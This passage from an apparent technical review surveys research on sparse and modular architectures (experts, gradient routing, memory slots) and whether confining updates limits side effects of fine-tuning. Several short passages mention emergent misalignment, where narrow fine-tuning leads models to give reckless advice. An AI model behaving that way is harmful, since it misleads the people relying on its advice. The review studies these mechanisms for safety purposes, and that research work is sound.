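The study also corrected the original figure. Tigges and colleagues had left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. Once it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

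The reply weakens the case that models are sparse, but it doesn't refute the claim that neurons have one main job. A large model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if every one were monosemantic, because it may take more things into account. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study to test the 90% figure.

Other work supports part of the Goodfire position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation about as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, a circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. Like Gao and colleagues' circuits for weight-sparse models, this result is about how few neurons a task needs.

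The choice of text could affect all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a short response to Goodfire, calls for tests on malicious prompts, nonsense text and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Such tests would be especially relevant to emergent misalignment, because a neuron that seems to have one job on ordinary web pages may have another, rare job that shows up only on harmful data.

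### Clean units that share a crowded stream

Even if every neuron has one job, features can interfere in the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

One part of this model's computation involves no neurons. Each input token adds a vector to the stream, and each possible next token has a vector that the model uses to read from it. The dot product of the two gives the input token's direct effect on the next token's score. The group calls it a *virtual weight* because the model doesn't store it as a separate number. Both ends of this weight are monosemantic, since each stands for exactly one token.

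There are about 16.8 million such pairs of tokens, but only about 2.1 million numbers in the model determine their virtual weights, so the weights can't all be set independently. Some become large as a by-product of others, and the group calls these *interference weights* when they are useless or harmful.

The clearest example involves the capitalized word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model has to predict the final "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it usually does little harm because other parts of the computation suppress "utions".

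To see how common such weights are, the group rewrote the whole model in terms of virtual weights, replacing its neurons with 4,096 estimated features that were meant to be cleaner. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. Training had therefore kept interference weak on typical text but had not eliminated it.

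However, the model was still complex after removing interference. Nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights were helpful on average, so the rewritten model still had more helpful weights than the original had parameters. The group suspects that a better choice of features would make the rewritten model sparser.

Turner and colleagues didn't fine-tune their model, but the algebra of a single layer suggests that doing so would cause thousands of side effects, each small compared with the intended change. Suppose a training step makes "E" more likely after "IN" by moving the vector for "IN" towards the readout vector for "E". The score of every other token then changes in proportion to the overlap between its readout vector and that of "E". For 4,096 vectors of equal length in 256 dimensions, Shi and colleagues' lower bound implies a typical overlap of at least 0.06. Fine-tuning could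 also weaken whatever had been suppressing "utions", and so turn a harmless interference weight into a harmful one.

Larger models have much wider streams, but they also have more neurons writing to them. The stream has 640 dimensions in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5,376 in the largest. With the counts from inneratom-ai, that works out to about 22 important neurons per dimension on each token in the smallest model and about 53 in the largest. These neurons are spread over many layers and needn't interfere, since several may write the same feature. But these figures don't show the stream becoming less crowded as models grow.

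### How much could sparse designs gain?

If Herbst and colleagues are right about dense models, sparse routing removes much of the sharing between neurons, and many current models already have this benefit. Mixtures of experts should then have fewer side effects than dense models, provided that sharing between neurons causes them. The probing results are biased in favour of experts, so they don't show how large the benefit is. Developers who rely on it would also have to check where the router sends the new data, since much of the apparent cleanness may come from the router.

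If Cammarata is right, experts can gain little by separating unrelated features, because few neurons mix them. Polysemantic neurons would also be a poor explanation for side effects, since dense Qwen models become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning even though most neurons in the Qwen family appear not to mix unrelated features. Extra neurons would still allow finer distinctions. A model with separate neurons for different kinds of car could learn something about one kind with less effect on the others, but it would also generalize less from one kind to another.

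Changing a neuron that has only one job can still cause side effects if fine-tuning works by adjusting the jobs neurons already have. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including models with emergent misalignment, with those of the original versions. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. For example, a neuron whose only job is to promote reckless advice could affect answers about both money and medicine.

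The work on interference weights suggests that cleaner neurons or more experts would not reduce overlap in the residual stream, and could increase it if the stream isn't widened. Weight sparsity acts on the stream more directly, because each neuron can read from only a few channels. Widening the stream would also help, but every layer reads from it and writes to it, so the whole model would need more compute to run.

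## Training experts or regions to specialize

Developers train an ordinary router to make predictions accurate and to spread the load evenly over the experts. This training doesn't reward keeping subjects apart, so any separation is a by-product. Several groups have instead trained for separation directly, by limiting either which experts a text can use or which weights it can change. Most of their results give coarse evidence about whether these networks share fewer features, because they show whether whole subjects share experts, not how many features share a neuron. A few also give evidence about side effects.

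### One pool of experts per document

In a standard mixture of experts, the router can select any of the experts for each token, so a single article about medicine may use most of them. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model that limits each document to a subset of the experts, called a pool. The router scores all the experts for every token in the document. The training algorithm averages these scores over the document and puts the experts with the highest averages in the pool. Each token then uses its highest-scoring experts from that pool. Even without subject labels, similar documents tend to get similar pools, and training on those documents makes the experts in the pool better at their subject.

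The usual penalty for uneven load makes this harder, because developers often calculate it separately on each processor, from a batch that may contain only a few documents. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead calculated expert use over the documents on many processors, so all the experts could be equally busy overall while each document used only some of them. This made training much more stable. The result also supports Lasy and colleagues' suggestion that load balancing scatters subjects across experts. But the standard model in the comparison balanced its load over many documents too, and it still didn't separate subjects well.

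Each document's pool has a random size, from eight experts to all of them. In a smaller trial, a model trained with 32 experts in every pool scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when it could use 32 experts, but 33.6% when it could use all 128. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of which runs on every token. The researchers trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same 1 trillion tokens. For each group of related MMLU subjects, they ranked the experts by how much the router used them on sample questions and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The standard model's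 score fell by about 10 and 15 points. Both full models scored about 43% and guessing gives 25%, so a 15-point loss left the standard model only about 3 points above guessing.

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two full models as equally good, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
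| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Models trained on 130 billion tokens differed in the same direction on all five, so the small cost is probably real.

Developers can also add some of this separation late in training. The group took a standard model trained on 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only for a final 50 billion. Keeping only a quarter of its experts then lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the model that had used pools from the start.

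### Why a subset that works alone may not be safe to update alone

A model that can answer biology questions with 32 of its 128 experts may still need those 32 for other subjects. The MMLU results cover 16 groups of subjects. With 32 experts per group and only 128 in each layer, each expert is used for four groups on average. EMO does separate subjects better than a standard model. On a scale where 1 means identical use of experts, most pairs of web-page topics scored above 0.6 in the standard model, while EMO's scores were below 0.4, especially in later layers. Neither model separated topics much in early layers.

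Fine-tuning one subset could also change the parts that all the subsets share, including the always-active expert.

The group fine-tuned the subsets but tested each one only on its own subject. After training on school mathematics, a subset with 16 experts scored 28.3% on GSM8K, compared with 27.8% for the full model after the same training. On MMLU, the 16-expert subsets scored 40.1% and the full model 43.6%. So a small subset can learn a new task well, but these scores don't show what happened to other skills.

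In a preliminary test, Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned 32 experts and put them back into the full model in place of the originals. The resulting model did better than the original full model but worse than the fine-tuned subset alone. They gave no scores for subjects outside the training data. Such scores would make this a direct test of the side-effect claim, particularly if the researchers did the same with a standard model.

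### Deciding which data can change which weights

EMO controls which parts of the network process a text and leaves the router to learn the details, whereas gradient routing controls which parts learn from the text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying each training example's gradients by a mask. Where the mask is 0, the example has no effect on the weights, and where it is 1, training proceeds as usual. The mask affects only the update, so the whole network can still be used to make the prediction.

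Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients for the token "California" in 13 layers of a language model, so that the token could write to only one residual channel there. After training, that channel was most closely aligned with "California", but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also among the closest tokens, even though their gradients had not been masked. They call this *absorption*. Once a region holds a useful feature, the model also uses it for related text, so there is less need to learn the same feature elsewhere. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it also means that a region reserved for one topic can end up being used for related topics.

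In a larger experiment, the group trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and directed the updates from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a region of 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting this region raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on virology text.

The group then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, and tried to restore its virology knowledge by training on two virology examples. Afterward, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on virology, so the neurons had held some virology knowledge that was hard to recover. But the initial damage shows that an update confined to one region can still affect performance on other topics. The masks limited what the virology tokens could change, but other text could still activate and train the same neurons.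 If fine-tuning had later altered those neurons, performance on general text would probably have worsened too.

### Teaching the rest of the network to do without a region

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this problem by switching the reserved region off during part of the training. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For biology articles, they ran the whole network but updated only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched that part off, so the rest of the network had to learn to work without it. For the remaining articles, they trained the whole network as usual.

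After deleting the reserved part, the group compared the model with others that had never seen the biology articles. It was worse at biology than those with the same level of general knowledge, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The drop in general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute. The model also had a higher loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained on everything except the biology articles. Some of this difference may reflect the general drop, but it also suggests that the reserved part had absorbed knowledge used in neighbouring subjects.

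The group then measured absorption in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a region reserved for Spanish. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled, which allowed those stories to update any weight. In one model, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of less than 1%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

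This is relevant to side effects because it shows that a region can keep attracting updates without masks. Shilov and colleagues also measured the gradients that new stories produced in a trained model with the masks turned off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved part than in the rest of the model. In the rest, the gradients from English stories were only slightly larger than those from Spanish ones. Fine-tuning such a model on Spanish without masks would therefore still change the weights it uses for English. Whether its English would get worse depends on the direction of those changes, which the researchers leave to future work.

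In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. They gave each layer a separate small module for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A label on the training data determines which module is used, so there is no learned router. Text from one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. For most general text, all the modules are off.

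To measure how much capability a model retained, the group calculated the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on stories, removing modules left scores of 0.94 for general stories and 0.95 for the topics whose modules remained. Separate models, trained on data filtered to exclude the unwanted topics, scored 0.96 on both. On stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, the modular model scored 0.61 and the filtered models scored 0.65. The modules had therefore confined most of the topic-specific knowledge, and removing them had little effect on the rest.

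The advantage was larger when labels were missing. When the group labelled only half of the data for models with 800 million parameters, the modular model had a retention score of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for models trained without the labelled examples. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models retained less by this measure. Filtered models showed the same trend, so the trend probably reflects how much subject-specific knowledge larger models learn rather than better separation between modules.

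One comparison weakens the case for building separation into pretraining. The group also trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and added a LoRA adapter for each subject. With complete labels, the adapters worked about as well as the modules. The modules did better when labels were missing, and also when several subjects were switched on at once, because the adapters interfered with each other. A developer who has well-labelled data for one skill and wants to add it without disturbing the rest may only need to freeze the model and train an adapter that can be switched off.

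Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the removed subjects to see how easily the knowledge came back, but they didn't check whether this made the models worse at other subjects. They also say they don't know whether later training stages, such as instruction tuning, would preserve the separation.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, further trained three pretrained mixtures of experts to try to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer could delete before release.

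They first found the experts that the router used more for hazardous biology text than for general text. They copied eight of these in each layer and weakened the originals. In further training, biology text could update only the new experts, while general text updated only the old ones, with the new ones turned off. Both kinds of text also trained the router, with extra penalties that steered biology text towards the new experts and general text away from them. The attention layers and other shared parts stayed frozen.

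In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 62.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so about two thirds of the knowledge measured by the test remained. The group therefore added an unlearning step, which scrambles the model's activations on biology text, and accuracy fell to 32.4%. When they put the new experts back, it returned to 80.8%. This suggests that the new experts held nearly everything the model needed for the test, but that the rest of the model also held much of it before the unlearning step.

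It did matter which experts were deleted. In Intern-S2, another of the models, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

The models also lost some other knowledge along with the hazardous biology. The Qwen model's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% after both steps. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decrease. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects after both steps, and 85.8% when the group applied only the unlearning step to the original model. The deleted experts apparently held ordinary biology as well as hazardous biology. This would be expected if the two rely on common features, which adding experts would not separate.

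The group then fine-tuned several versions of each model on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed. Any recovery of hazardous-biology knowledge was therefore a side effect. The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy on the hazardous-biology test.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Unlearning only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
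| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Same, but with the new experts present during fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% |

For the last row, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. Fine-tuning was otherwise ordinary, with no masks, and could change every weight. Accuracy rose by about 31 points when the model was fine-tuned without the new experts, but by only about 10 when they were present during fine-tuning and then deleted. In the other two models, having the experts present reduced the gain by 10 and 14 points. They suggest that the router kept sending biology-like tokens to the new experts, which then absorbed the updates that would have restored the knowledge elsewhere.

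This is the most direct evidence here that separate experts can limit a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. However, the benefit appears only after the developer deletes the experts that absorbed the change. With those experts still in place, the fine-tuned model scored 81.7%. The evidence also covers only one side effect, the return of knowledge that the researchers had just suppressed, which may behave differently from the loss of a normal skill or the spread of bad behaviour.

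### Many small experts

Another way to reduce sharing is to use so many experts that each can have a narrow role. Large numbers of ordinary experts require many parameters because each expert has its own weight matrices. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) avoids this by building all the experts from a common set of smaller factors, so a layer can combine thousands of them without calculating their full matrices.

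The group fine-tuned image classifiers with such layers, then deleted one expert at a time to see which of 1,000 kinds of object the classifier could no longer recognize. Deleting a perfectly specialized expert would reduce accuracy to zero for one kind and leave it unchanged for all the others. On average, the experts came steadily closer to this ideal as their number rose from 32 to 1,024, though the average excluded experts whose deletion had no effect on accuracy. This test is better evidence of specialization than looking at the images that activate an expert most, because it measures what the classifier loses without that expert.

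The group also used the experts to make selective edits. A 128-expert classifier of celebrity photographs recognized blond hair in 40.9% of blond men. The researchers identified the experts most active on these photographs and, without retraining, adjusted the output whenever those experts were active. Accuracy for blond men rose to 84.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. A standard correction that didn't use the experts achieved almost the same improvement, but lowered overall accuracy to 92.4%. A similar edit for age raised accuracy on older women from 55.5% to 86.6%, but lowered overall accuracy by 4.4 points. This edit was less selective, presumably because some of the experts used for older women also processed many other faces.

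Retraining these experts would be riskier than editing their outputs, because they are all built from the same factors. A gradient step that changes those factors for one image changes the weights of every expert. So even highly specialized experts could offer little protection against side effects, unless the developer froze the shared factors.

Monet (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) and MoE-X (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) are designed to make the experts in language models more interpretable. Wang, Bhagia and Min point out that such designs don't ensure that a subset of experts can work without the others.

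### Losses that push experts apart

Developers can also keep an ordinary architecture and add a penalty when experts do the same thing. In *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to the training loss for every pair of experts that ran on the same token. The penalty was the squared cosine similarity of the two experts' activations, which is lowest when the activations are at right angles. A second term lowered the loss when the router sent tokens along consistent paths from one layer to the next.

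The group proved that when two experts process the same token, the cosine similarity of their activations equals the cosine similarity of the gradients for their output weights. This follows from the gradient rule for linear layers. The experts' outputs are added together, so both experts receive the same error gradient, scaled by the router's weighting. Their updates can therefore differ in direction only if their activations do. Making the activations less similar thus makes the two experts learn different things from the token.

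In a model with 0.4 billion parameters, the overlap between active experts fell further with both terms than with the first alone. But the first term penalizes this overlap, so the decrease is not independent evidence that the experts had narrower roles. The group also did not test selective editing or measure how fine-tuning affected skills outside the training data.

The penalty also addresses a different kind of sharing from the one that should cause side effects. Two experts have separate weights, so training one doesn't directly change the other, however similar their activations are. Side effects arise when different inputs use the same expert in similar ways. Hu and colleagues deliberately don't restrict features shared between different tokens, so an expert could satisfy the penalty on every token and still use the same neurons for many unrelated subjects.

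## Forgetting tests: does confining an update protect other skills?

Several groups have fine-tuned models while confining the changes to a few experts or memory slots, then checked which other skills got worse. These experiments directly test the claim about side effects, which they measure as lost skills. They provide much less evidence about feature sharing, because none of the groups counted the features on each neuron or weight. The groups also didn't check for harmful behavior after fine-tuning.

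### How researchers score forgetting

When a model learns several tasks in turn, researchers can test it on each task right after training on that task and again at the end. The average change is the *backward transfer*:

BWT = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (final score on task *i* − score just after learning task *i*)

Negative backward transfer means forgetting. If a model scores 70% on a task just after learning it and 60% at the end, that task contributes −10 points. The measure covers only the tasks in the sequence, so a model could lose most of what it learned in pretraining without changing its backward transfer.

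Researchers can also test a model on benchmarks unrelated to the new data, before and after fine-tuning. This is closer to the definition of collateral change, but the result depends on the choice of benchmarks, and a model that starts near chance can't score much lower afterward.

With either measure, a method that teaches the model less will usually cause less forgetting. For example, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of a language model on 1,000 trivia facts using plain gradient descent, and varied only the learning rate. The scores are F1, which here measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

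| Learning rate | New facts | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

At the lowest rate, the model forgot nothing because it had barely changed. Almost any new method could look safe when compared with only the bottom row. A fair comparison has to match the methods on how much the model learns, or run each method at many settings and compare the full range of results.

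### Adapters with experts still forget

In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in sequence, including judging the stance of Chinese microblog posts, summarizing council meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news.

The researchers froze two dense models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, and added small LoRA modules to the layers of neurons. In the standard version, each layer had four of these modules, which served as experts, and a router that chose one for each token. Training changed only the modules and routers. The experiment therefore tests modular updates to a dense model, although the paper's title suggests fine-tuning a model built with experts.

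The table compares this design with a single LoRA module used for every task and the group's own design, which routes several slices of each token's vector separately. The scores just after learning can be calculated from the other two columns, since backward transfer is the difference between those scores and the final ones.

| Model | Added modules | Just after learning | At the end | Backward transfer |
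|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | One shared LoRA | 48.5 | 29.5 | −19.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Standard experts | 49.0 | 37.8 | −11.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Experts for each slice | 51.2 | 46.7 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | One shared LoRA | 61.3 | 54.0 | −7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard experts | 60.6 | 55.1 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Experts for each slice | 62.0 | 56.9 | −5.1 |

All three designs learned the tasks about equally well, so unequal learning doesn't explain the differences. In the small model, experts reduced forgetting considerably, but the remaining loss of 11.2 points is still large. A method without experts did better, with a backward transfer of −8.1. It trains LoRA modules with a penalty that keeps the updates for each new task at right angles to those for earlier tasks. However, this method requires information about when one task ends and the next begins, which a router doesn't need.

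### Why the experts forgot

Chen and colleagues blame the router's input. A transformer's attention layer has several heads that each gather different information from the text. The model combines their outputs into one vector, and the router chooses an expert based on that vector. It can therefore send tokens that differ in important ways to the same expert.

To measure this, the group described each token by four properties: its subject area, the stance expressed in the text, how common the token is, and its position. If a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of the old-task tokens sent to an expert has combination *c* of these properties, the expert's *effective number of combinations* is

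*N*<sub>eff</sub> = 1 / Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub>²

An expert that receives four combinations equally often has an effective number of 4. If one combination makes up 70% of its tokens and three others make up 10% each, the effective number is about 1.9. The experts' values were well above 1 in every layer, so they received a mix of combinations. This is coarse evidence about sharing, because it describes which combinations reach an expert and not how the expert's neurons are divided among them.

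Experts with higher effective numbers also showed larger increases in loss on old tasks after further training. The group compared experts within bands that handled equal amounts of old-task text, so a large number of rarely used experts doesn't explain the trend. But this is a correlation in one small model on two tasks, and experts that receive mixed tokens may differ from the others in other ways.

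The gradients fit the explanation less well than the group suggests. Tokens with the same combination of properties produced similar gradients, while the average gradients of different combinations had a cosine similarity near zero, which the group takes as a sign of conflict. But by the spillover formula, a small update at right angles to another combination's gradient should barely change the loss on that combination. For the loss to rise, the gradients would have to point in opposing directions, or small effects would have to build up over many steps.

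Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem that links mixing to forgetting. Suppose an update is harmless for a few combinations. If an expert's tokens are spread over many combinations, those few contain only a limited share of the tokens. For example, with an effective number of 16, any four combinations contain at most half of the expert's tokens, so at least half are unprotected. Chen and colleagues assume that an update is likely to raise the loss on each unprotected combination by at least some minimum amount. Under that assumption, the smallest possible average increase in loss grows or stays the same as the effective number rises.

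The theorem's result depends mainly on its assumption about unprotected combinations. The proof limits how much one step can change the loss in either direction. Under that limit, the guaranteed increase in loss is positive only if an update harms each unprotected combination more than half the time. Gradients at right angles give no reason to expect harm that often. The theorem also sets only a minimum on forgetting, so an expert with a higher effective number could still forget less in practice.

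### Routing slices separately

The group's remedy is to divide each token's vector into slices and give each slice its own router and four experts. Eight slices allow 4⁸, or 65,536, possible routes through a layer.

To test whether having so many routes was enough to reduce forgetting, the group built a standard version with 26 experts, five of which run on each token, allowing 65,780 combinations. It had about as many parameters as the sliced version, but its backward transfer was −9.3, compared with −4.5 for the sliced one, so the number of routes explains only a small part of the improvement. However, nearly all of the difference in final scores comes from one task, classifying statements about US monetary policy, on which the sliced version scored 67.3 and the standard one 40.5. On the other seven tasks, the sliced version averaged 43.8 and the standard one 43.4.

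The order of the tasks matters a lot too. In one alternative order, backward transfer was −18.3 with standard experts and −9.6 with slices.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the new design made little difference, improving backward transfer from −5.5 to −5.1. Even the single shared LoRA lost only 7.3 points, so there was less forgetting to prevent. With 16 slices, the new design's final average was 56.9, compared with 55.1 for the standard experts, but with two, four or eight slices it was only 52.6 to 54.5. The design might help more on harder sequences, but this experiment gives little reason to expect large gains in bigger models.

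### Training only the relevant experts

In models pretrained with experts, the developer can more simply train the experts that the new data uses most and freeze everything else. *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early study from the Chinese company DeepSeek, called this *expert-specialized fine-tuning*. The study used DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 66 experts in each layer. Two are shared experts that run on every token, and the router chooses six of the other 64 for each token.

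They first ran about 131,000 tokens of the new training data through the model. In each layer, they ranked the routed experts by how often the router chose them, and selected from the top until the selected experts accounted for 20% of all choices. A second version ranked experts by the router's average scores and used a threshold of 10%. Depending on the task, this selected an average of 2 to 15 experts per layer. Tokens could still go to any expert during training, but only the selected experts could change.

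The group trained separate models for mathematics, code, and four narrower tasks: interpreting commands for home appliances, summarizing customer-service calls, predicting legal judgments, and translating Cherokee. They then tested general ability on seven benchmarks. The table shows averages for the version based on the router's choices. "Shared parts" means the shared experts, attention layers, routers, and embeddings.

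| Parts trained | Weights trained | New tasks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Relevant experts | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Relevant experts and shared experts | 1.85 billion | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Relevant experts and all shared parts | 2.7 billion | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| All shared parts but no routed experts | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |

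Some of this is the usual trade-off, since freezing the shared parts preserved more general ability but also reduced learning. But training the shared parts lowered general ability by 2.4 points, while training the relevant experts lowered it by 0.9, even though the two involved similar numbers of weights and produced similar gains on the new tasks. This fits the idea that updates cause more side effects when they change weights that all inputs use. LoRA did worse on both measures, scoring 44.9 on the new tasks and 59.1 on general ability.

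All these runs included an equal amount of general instruction data, which itself protects old skills. Without that data, the differences were larger. General ability was then 62.3 after training the relevant experts, 58.5 after full fine-tuning and 55.0 after LoRA. Training the relevant experts on the four narrow tasks lowered the average score for mathematics and code from 40.5 to 39.7, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 31.5 and LoRA to 28.1.

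The learning rate may explain part of the advantage. Wang and colleagues chose the best rate for each method, and the rate for expert-specialized fine-tuning was a third of the rate for full fine-tuning. As a control, they also trained randomly chosen experts. This produced scores on the new tasks that were 2.8 points lower on average than training the relevant experts, but the group doesn't report the effect on general ability. So we can't tell whether choosing the *relevant* experts protected other skills, or whether training any few experts would have done so.

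### A failure to protect mathematics

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, found that the same method, expert-specialized fine-tuning, gave almost no protection. They trained OLMoE on commonsense questions and then tested it on seven sets of mathematics problems. The original model averaged 17.8%, compared with 11.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.7% after expert-specialized fine-tuning.

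The model also learned less from expert-specialized fine-tuning, averaging 64.4% on commonsense questions compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that learns less should keep more of its old skills, so the near-tie in mathematics counts against the method. The model may have learned less because the method freezes experts that the task needs only occasionally. In a separate test on gpt-oss-20b, deleting the eight least-used of the 32 experts in each layer lowered the average mathematics score from 77.9% to 64.5%.

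The two studies might disagree because OLMoE was poor at mathematics to begin with, which leaves less room to see a difference between methods. They may also have treated the router differently. He and colleagues describe expert-specialized fine-tuning as training the router just as ordinary fine-tuning does, whereas the DeepSeek group froze it. If the router did change, mathematics problems could have gone to different experts even though most experts were unchanged.

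Their other comparisons don't show a simple relation between spreading updates and forgetting. DenseMixer, which runs every expert during training so that the router can learn from all of them, reduced the mathematics score to 6.4%. The group's own method keeps two experts active on every token, which should cause more side effects if confining updates protects other skills. But it left the mathematics score at 11.9% and produced the best commonsense score, 72.0%.

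### A new expert for new languages

Developers can also add an expert without changing the old ones. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with languages in *Group then Scale*. They briefly trained Gemma 2B, a dense model, on each of 18 languages separately to see which weights changed. They put languages that caused similar changes together, forming nine groups, and gave the 40% of layers that changed most one expert per group. They then trained the model on all 18 languages and taught the router to recognize which group a token came from.

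To add Belarusian, Malayalam, Marathi and Serbian, they copied the existing expert that best predicted each language and trained only the copy and the router. For comparison, they trained a dense model on the same languages.

They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better. On older languages with medium or small amounts of training text, perplexity rose by about 2.0 in the dense model but only 0.7 in the model with experts. On languages with the most text, it rose by 1.4 in the dense model and 0.6 in the model with experts. The model with experts also learned all four new languages slightly better. For Marathi, for example, it reached a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 6.1 for the dense model. Learning less therefore can't explain its smaller increases on the older languages.

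However, freezing could explain this. Li and colleagues let the dense model change freely but froze nearly all of the model with experts, which was also more than twice as large. They didn't try adding a new block to the dense model and freezing the rest.

The remaining damage probably came from the router. The old experts and all the shared layers did not change, so old languages could get worse only if the router started sending some of their tokens to a new expert or weighting the experts differently. *MoB* (2025) treats this as a general flaw in expert designs, because the router is also a trained network and can forget how to route one task when it learns another. The toy experts of Li, Lin and colleagues had the same problem and kept forgetting until the router's training stopped.

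Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CP-MoE* that existing methods with LoRA experts either separate tasks so strongly that they can't help each other, or let new tasks overwrite weights that earlier tasks depend on. Their method first trains a temporary expert on each new task, then uses it to guide how the permanent experts change.

### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, used much smaller units than experts. They pretrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a *memory layer* replaced one of the 22 layers of neurons. The memory layer works much like a mixture of experts, but with a million tiny slots in place of the experts. Each slot has a learned key vector and a learned value vector. For each token, the layer forms four queries, finds the 32 slots whose keys best match each query, and outputs a weighted sum of their values.

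Even so, training every slot that the new data used caused a lot of forgetting. Some slots serve general purposes, such as predicting grammar, and nearly all text uses them. The group therefore borrowed a formula from document search that gives high scores to words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. For each training batch, the score of slot *i* is

(*c*<sub>i</sub>/*C*) × log((*N* + 1)/(*n*<sub>i</sub> + 1))

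Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is how often the batch used the slot, and *C* is the batch's total number of slot uses. *N* is the number of batches of ordinary web text used for comparison (1,000), and *n*<sub>i</sub> is how many of those batches used the slot. If all 1,000 used it, the logarithm is zero, so the slot scores zero no matter how often the new batch uses it. If only nine did, the logarithm is about 4.6. The algorithm updates the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, including the keys. All the matching slots still contribute to the output.

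In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single fact, and the algorithm updated 500 slots. Afterwards, F1 on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, had fallen by 11% with the memory method, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. In a second test, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. The methods reached the same score on questions about the passages, and the memory method again caused much less forgetting.

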